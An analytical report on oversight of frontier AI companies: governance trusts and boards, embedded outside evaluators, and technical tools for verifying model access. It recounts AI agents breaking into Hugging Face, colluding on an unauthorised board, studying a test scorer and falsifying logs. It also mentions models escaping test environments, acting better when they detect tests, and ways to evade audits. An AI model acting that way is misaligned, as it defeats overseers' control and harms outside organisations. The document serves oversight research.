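Looking for sudden increases is less useful because normal use is changing so fast. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Reviewers should therefore ask for the purpose of each large job, even if its size is normal. They would probably still miss someone planting a loyalty in an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training a new one. Dataset checks have to cover that case.

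All four safeguards work well against a rogue engineer. A chief executive who can dismiss the reviewers is harder to stop, so a company needs a body that can overrule its management.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Its trustees own no shares in the company. They include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some influence over who oversees it.

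The trust's power comes from a special class of stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned public offering, this stock generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust can't use it to dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so the trustees would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block major decisions, under terms Anthropic has not disclosed.

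A trust entitled to appoint most of a company's directors can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, lists who held the board's seven seats in early October. Anthropic's trust was entitled to fill four but had left one empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust, one chosen by investors, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president. Because the chief executive breaks ties, management would have won any vote in which the investors' director sided with the Amodeis, although the trust could have changed that by filling its empty seat.

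Once Anthropic goes public, a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that block, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders could control the block.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the trust could restrain a chief executive who abused his position only after his colleagues had lost confidence in him. The power to overrule the trust might still be a useful protection against reckless trustees.

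Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire technical advisers, though, and independence may matter more than expertise when the task is to say no to a chief executive. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of two directors, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The trust elected both. But Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee, which normally has only independent members.

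There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling management. It may never have needed to, or it may have persuaded managers in private. Because the trust agreement is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust would win a serious dispute.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's overseers have more direct power. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds and sells the models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

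The weakness is that the foundation and the company are not separate enough. At the time of the restructuring, they had almost the same directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat only on the foundation's board.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can order | Known cases of overruling management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with the company | Election and removal of most directors; other powers undisclosed | None |
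| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its existing directors | Appointment and removal of the company's directors | An earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023 but had to take him back |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Safety measures, including a halt to a release | None |

The only real test so far came in November 2023, when the non-profit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

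That episode can support either side of the coup argument. The employees used their power to refuse, the check that Davidson and his co-authors fear losing, to defeat a board that was trying to restrain an executive. If AI had done most of OpenAI's work, the board might have prevailed, but employees would also have had much less power to stop an abuse by Altman.

More recent restraint at OpenAI seems to have come from management. When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Nothing public shows that the committee ordered this. OpenAI also chose to withdraw an internal model that had posted test results online against instructions, but Transformer says it took at least ten weeks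 to disclose the incident. These decisions are to the managers' credit, but they don't show what would happen if the managers wanted to go ahead and the committee objected.

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together control a majority at its parent company, so directors at both companies serve with the founders' consent.

A trust or committee would be more credible if it published its powers, reported how often it had used them, and its members could not be removed for using them. It also needs its own sources of information. Directors who meet a few times a year mostly know what executives choose to show them, and a committee with the power to stop a release cannot use that power if it does not know the model exists.

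## Checking a company's safety claims from inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to internal systems and staff, and provides a source of information that does not depend on the company's executives. The evaluator checks safety claims, which are a company's verifiable statements about a model's behaviour, its safeguards or its security. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let such assessors in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to use outside auditors.

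Before then, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. And a model that detects it is being tested may behave better. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this argument. But it is right about the timing, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI.

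### Turning a promise into a test

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. She adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. The assessor's first task is therefore to establish exactly what the company is claiming.

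The claim "We monitor our AI agents" is too vague to test because it leaves out which agents are monitored, how often and over what period. A better version would be "From July to September, our software reviewed at least 99% of the sessions in which an AI agent could run code on our systems."

Before anyone looks at the data, the company and the assessor should list what would prove the claim false. Here the list might include more than 1% of sessions going unreviewed, a group of machines the software never covered, or logs that someone edited afterwards. Without a list, the company can dismiss each bad result as an exception.

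The list also shows that the assessor needs access to a second record, such as a log of which chips were busy. A test based only on the monitoring team's own records would miss any session that the team forgot or left out. Private interviews help as well, since an engineer may know about a machine that appears in neither record.

The test can use a small sample. Suppose the assessor picks 300 sessions at random from the chip log and finds that the software reviewed all of them. If the true share were below 99%, a result that good would happen less than 5% of the time. If one session had gone unreviewed, the assessor would need a sample of about 475, with no other failures, to support the same conclusion. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the software detects violations. To test that, the assessor could stage 50 harmless ones and count how many it flags.

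The written report should give the claim, the tests, the results and anything the assessor could not examine. The company then marks what it wants to remove, giving a reason from a list agreed at the start. The assessor must remain free to tell readers that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

Publication comes last, once the company has had time to fix any flaws that an attacker could use. OpenAI included such a period among seven principles for assessors that it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable as long as the period has a fixed end, such as the 90 days that security researchers commonly allow software makers.

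### How much confidence a review can give

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to rate how much evidence supports an auditor's verdict. At each higher level, auditors see more non-public information and depend less on the company's word. At level 1, they examine a particular system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 4, they check continuously and well enough to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive them. Rival governments might want that much assurance before relying on a treaty. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

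A clean result at level 1 is good evidence that an honest company has not missed something obvious, but weak evidence that the company is honest. METR, the non-profit that has done most of this work, acknowledged this in October 2025, after its first review of an Anthropic risk report. It had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and said its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

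More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. Each company should use several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should disclose their methods and the terms of their access, and the company should not be able to punish them by suing them or cutting their funding. The signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and for a few purposes, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

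Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which are now evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI, so they were partly asking for better terms for themselves. But many others, including Hinton and Russell, are university researchers with much less to gain.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters article published by NDTV. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic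 compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. This comparison is slightly too favourable to Anthropic, because a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

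On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. Apollo is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will check:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
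- no model has attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

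| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | A set area for each assessor |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, code, data and records, depending on the task |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Under Apollo's terms, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
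| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo needs OpenAI's approval |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

Critics say OpenAI's programme is much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, says that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without being on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's promise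 of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson says assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

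A narrow assessment can still answer its own question well, and testing Apollo's four claims is much easier than following a general instruction to look for risks. But OpenAI has a large say in which questions assessors ask. The approval rule is harder to defend, because the employees with the most worrying things to say may be the least willing to let OpenAI know they are talking to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This guards against rumour, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But OpenAI could still prevent Apollo from publishing a true account that no document supports.

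Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He hopes it will lead to a fuller one.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

The best-known outside investigation came before either arrangement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then let in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

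METR published their findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Journalists often describe the agents' aim more loosely as cheating on the test. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is studying the scorer.

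Three people could not have read all of this material themselves. At one minute per message or file, reading it would have taken them about 49 working days. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Investigators can limit this problem by reading a random sample themselves. But even if they found no sign of a behaviour in 300 messages, it could still appear in almost 700 of the 70,000, more than enough to plan a crime. The inquiry's broad findings, such as how many agents took part, are therefore more reliable than any conclusion that something did not happen.

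METR is now investigating similar incidents at Anthropic, whose models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### What METR has found at Anthropic

OpenAI's new assessors have had little time to produce results. If they began on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks end on 28 December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Most of the published evidence about what outside review can achieve comes from METR's work at Anthropic.

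METR has generally agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising how it reached them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or otherwise act against its developers' wishes. METR agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence isn't available for a model that is still running only inside the company.

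According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR five passages redacted from the public version of the sabotage report and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR (2026) was harsher in May about Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk from automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer is 5% of the total. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

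METR had more serious doubts about the August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had also read a private version of that report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".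 The public statement was not false, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close the estimate was to two.

METR published its own estimate of the speed-up the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They compared Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 with the earlier trend, and found that the scores were rising 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

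That interval understates the uncertainty. With other reasonable methods of analysis, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 (barely any acceleration) to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with the company improving its models only about twice as fast. People may overrate their own gains, or most of the time saved may go into work that does little to improve the next model.

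Readers cannot judge METR's estimate for themselves because Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster too, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

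McCandlish has a point, since nobody can withdraw a published method. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, as he acknowledged. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR. Rivals would learn nothing new from that, and the public would no longer have to rely on a single organisation's judgement.

METR staff have also found weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and Bot Mutiny reports similar findings at OpenAI.

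### Who pays, who chooses and who else is a client

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR still depends on the companies indirectly, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors and can decline to invite one back. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

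Evaluators and AI companies also recruit from the same small group of people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed in its November report on the speed-up that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from assessing it, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

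Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic will pay for this directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter opposes this kind of tie. The energy company Enron illustrates the risk. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Congress later banned auditors from selling most other services to the public companies they audit.

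It is hard to judge how independent Goodfire is. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance.

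"The problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC, in an article carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A shared fund that the companies pay into would solve part of the problem. A body that none of them controls would choose the assessors, though the companies would still have to let them in. Placing twenty assessors at each of six companies, at an assumed $400,000 a year each, would cost $48 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, so either could cover the full cost with about a quarter of that.

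An assessor that works for several rivals is less dependent on any one of them, but it also learns secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Having assessors work on company machines, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk. But the company could then log what they look at, so the agreement should specify who may read the logs.

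### What the assessors are not checking

Nearly all of this work concerns how models behave and whether the company would notice if they misbehaved. None of the four tasks at OpenAI, as announced, includes checking how well the company protects its model weights or who can run a model without its safeguards. METR's remit at Anthropic includes "practices", which could cover both, but its published reviews are about sabotage by models, automated research and the monitoring of agents.

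Even when METR looks at security, it mostly treats the AI as the possible intruder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside several companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. A thief who wanted the weights, or an executive who wanted a private copy of the model, would use some of the same weaknesses but also have other means, such as a badge, a budget and the authority to give orders.

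The gap exists partly because people who are good at testing models are not necessarily good at breaking into networks. Companies commission ordinary security audits, such as the SOC 2 reports that business customers ask for, but these check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, not whether it could stop a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and his colleagues wanted frontier audits to cover both security and safety claims, but the arrangements of autumn 2026 mostly cover safety.

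Anthropic had planned to let METR examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny. This shows that a company can withdraw a question after the assessors have started work on it. It is not evidence that Anthropic had something to hide, because METR had not reached a conclusion.

The missing checks also weaken the checks that assessors do carry out. Apollo may be able to show that the models it examined did not try to subvert OpenAI, but its result does not cover a copy it never knew existed.

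## Verifying who has access and what runs where

An access claim is a checkable statement about who can use a model, with which safeguards removed, and for what. Such claims are hard to settle through interviews. An embedded evaluator will learn about an undeclared copy of a model only if someone mentions it or a record reveals it. An honest employee may not know about a colleague's private copy, and a rival government would have little reason to believe the employee anyway. Technical evidence can help with both problems, but only if the company starts collecting it before anyone asks for it.

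### Fixing which model and which code

The company and the inspectors first have to agree on which model the claim is about. The company can publish a hash of the weights file as a fingerprint, much as Anthropic does with its reports of software flaws. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but if inspectors later find a file with the same hash on one of the company's machines, they know it is the same model.

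A hash identifies only one exact file. Rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash, and so does a little extra training to remove the model's refusals. A company could therefore run a nearly identical model and truthfully say that nobody had used the original. To prevent this, the company's claim has to cover every version made from the original, and the company has to record a new hash whenever it makes one. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that signs hashes of the model and its data during training, but it handles only simple models for tables and images.

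Attestation shows which code a machine is running. When a program starts in a chip's protected area, the hardware calculates the program's hash. To prevent the company from reusing an old reply, the inspector sends a fresh random number, which the hardware signs along with the hash using a protected key. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs.

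The inspector doesn't need to see the code, but has to trust the hardware, the manufacturer's signing system and an up-to-date list, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A Chinese inspector may not want to rely on an American manufacturer's key. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an approved program can still have flaws, so someone also has to examine the source code and confirm that it produces that program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that if the code is secret, an auditor could read it privately and attach a verdict to its hash.

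Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried to use attestation to prove that a safeguard was switched on. They ran an AI agent in a protected area on Amazon's cloud, inside a program that passed the agent's answers through a safety filter. They altered the filter code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in 100. The check caught every change. Responses took 34% longer on average, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

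However, the content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test, so proof that a filter ran is weak evidence that a system is safe. The attestation also covered only the program that called the AI models. The models, including the one that did the filtering, ran on outside services that users had to trust.

### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

A company's own log is weak evidence because the company or an intruder can edit it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

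*AI Identity* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to include in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. Changing one entry then changes every hash that follows. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to the inspectors at short intervals, for example every hour. After that, it cannot alter the earlier entries without being caught. The inspectors see only the hashes until they ask to open particular entries.

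The chain doesn't protect against entries that were false from the start. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a signed certificate for every answer, backed by a security chip. The certificate would include the time, the machine's identity, and hashes of the question, the answer and the model's weights. It would be much harder to fake than an ordinary log entry, but an engineer could still run the model on a machine that doesn't issue certificates.

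### Sampling, and what it misses

Inspectors can test whether log entries are true by re-running a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. This shows that the declared model produced the declared answer, but whoever does the re-running needs the weights and the customers' requests. The chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of checks).

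If 1% of the jobs in the log are really undeclared uses under a false description, 300 random checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. Rarer violations require more checks. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one violation when 0.1% of jobs are violations. The size of the log makes almost no difference, so a service that answers billions of requests needs about the same number of checks as a smaller one.

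The calculation fails if the company can leave jobs out of the log. Suppose it ran 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 were undeclared uses, and logged only the other 99,000. All 300 checks would pass, and so would a check of every entry in the log.

To close this hole, inspectors need a total that doesn't come from the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes "compute accounting". The inspectors estimate how much work the company's chips could have done, and the company has to account for all of it. For example, 10,000 chips running for a 90-day quarter provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If verified jobs and idle time account for 21 million of them, only 600,000 remain, so the company cannot have used those chips for a secret training run that needed 5 million. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends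 the same approach for proving that something did not happen.

The company could cheat by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took, so inspectors need to know how long those jobs should take. They also need to check that chips reported as idle are idle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that the chip was busy with something else, without revealing what it was computing.

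Compute accounting is much less useful for checking claims about access than claims about training. The 600,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example could run about 278 chips all quarter, enough for seven copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A few people might need only one copy to abuse the model. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals mainly to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because smaller uses could fall within the margin of error of power meters and other sensors.

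### Watching the cables and the building

Network traffic provides another record that the company does not write. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the company kept the data. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data and show which declared job it came from. If a job were missing from the log, the company would be unable to account for its traffic.

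The design is meant for parties that don't trust each other. Splitters in the optical fibre let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. The company can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are genuine. A separate secure facility would examine the data that matches the hashes, so inspectors never read customers' conversations.

The device cannot detect a hidden radio link, a drive that someone carries out or a person reading answers on a screen inside the building. Data could also leave hidden in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a company with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model this way in under three days, even if inspectors recomputed the answers. Making answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. DeepSeek has published software for that purpose, apparently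 with little loss of speed.

Physical inspection covers some of what network records miss. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables, seal doors and install cameras, but the company has to reveal the site's layout and equipment to them. They can see which machines are there but learn little about what the machines compute, and they can't visit a site they don't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, until location checks are reliable, cameras could show that declared chips stay in their data centre.

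### One claim from start to finish

If a company says that "no one outside a named group used the model without its safeguards last quarter", each part of that claim needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence needed | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "no one outside a named group" | A list of members, hashed before the quarter; a physical key for each login | A member who lends a key or passes on answers |
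| "used" | A tamper-evident log, traffic records and a total of chip-hours | A few requests made on site, on chips that seem idle |
| "the model" | Fingerprints of all versions; a list of machines that hold them | A copy or version that nobody declared |
| "without its safeguards" | Attestation of the model version and filter behind each answer | A safeguard that runs but doesn't work |
| "last quarter" | Recording from the first day to the last | Anything that happened while the recording was down |

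Before the quarter starts, the company gives the inspectors the hashes and the list of machines. The inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and check the cables. During the quarter, the company sends them the latest hash of its log every hour, and each machine attests to its code before it receives the key that decrypts the weights.

Afterwards, software compares every request logged as unsafeguarded with the list of members, which is feasible because comparing names is easy. The inspectors then re-run a sample of the requests logged as safeguarded to see whether the approved model and filter produce the recorded answers. They also add up the chip-hours, interview some staff in private and ask the company to explain randomly chosen traffic.

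Sampling cannot prove that no one broke the rules. After 3,200 clean checks, inspectors could fairly report that false entries probably made up less than 0.1% of the log. But if the company logged 10 million requests as safeguarded and 20 of those entries were false, 3,200 checks would have only about a 0.6% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to re-run about 1.4 million requests. Attestation is better suited to catching rare violations because it covers every answer on the machines that use it.

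The most worrying gap is that a chief executive outside the named group could ask a member to run a request and bring back the answer. The keys, logs and attestations would all be in order, and the company's claim about who has access might even be literally true. The company should require members to record who asked for each piece of work, though a member willing to help could also lie about who asked.

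### How mature the tools are

| Tool | Progress so far | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | Ordinary software | Agreement on which versions to cover |
| Attestation | Commercial products; a small trial with safeguards | Protection against attackers who own the hardware |
| Tamper-evident log | Ordinary software | Signed certificates for every answer |
| Re-running declared work | Tests on open-weight models | A data centre that both sides trust |
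| Network records | A design and a small software simulation | A working device, and attempts to defeat it |
| Physical inspection | Possible now | Permission to enter, and enough inspectors |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools for monitoring and controlling chips. Physical inspection is ready now, but attestation strong enough for governments to rely on still needs research, as does proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. A project started today might therefore take five and a half to eight years.

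A second paper, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), covers models in use and rates 20 tools. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial products, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari puts certificates for every answer in a category expected to take roughly five to ten years. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the tools, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

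Checking domestic companies is easier. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes attested logs as fairly quick to introduce but probably not secure against skilled attackers with unrestricted access to the machines. The logs may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide from its own government a major effort to defeat them.

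Researchers largely agree on what to build first. Scher and Thiergart want early work on building data centres that rival states can both trust, tracking chips and protecting model weights. Baker and colleagues add network devices, power sensors and tamper-proof cases for servers, along with pilot projects and paid attempts to break each tool. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, so they could start sooner, but they work only if enough people know about a violation and are willing to report it. In the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, methods for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh in importance.

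### Secrecy and inspection between rivals

Inspectors who could see everything relevant to a company's claim about who has access would also see the model weights, the customers' requests and many of the company's methods. Thieves want the same things, so a company has a good reason to keep inspectors out, but a company with something to hide can give that reason too.

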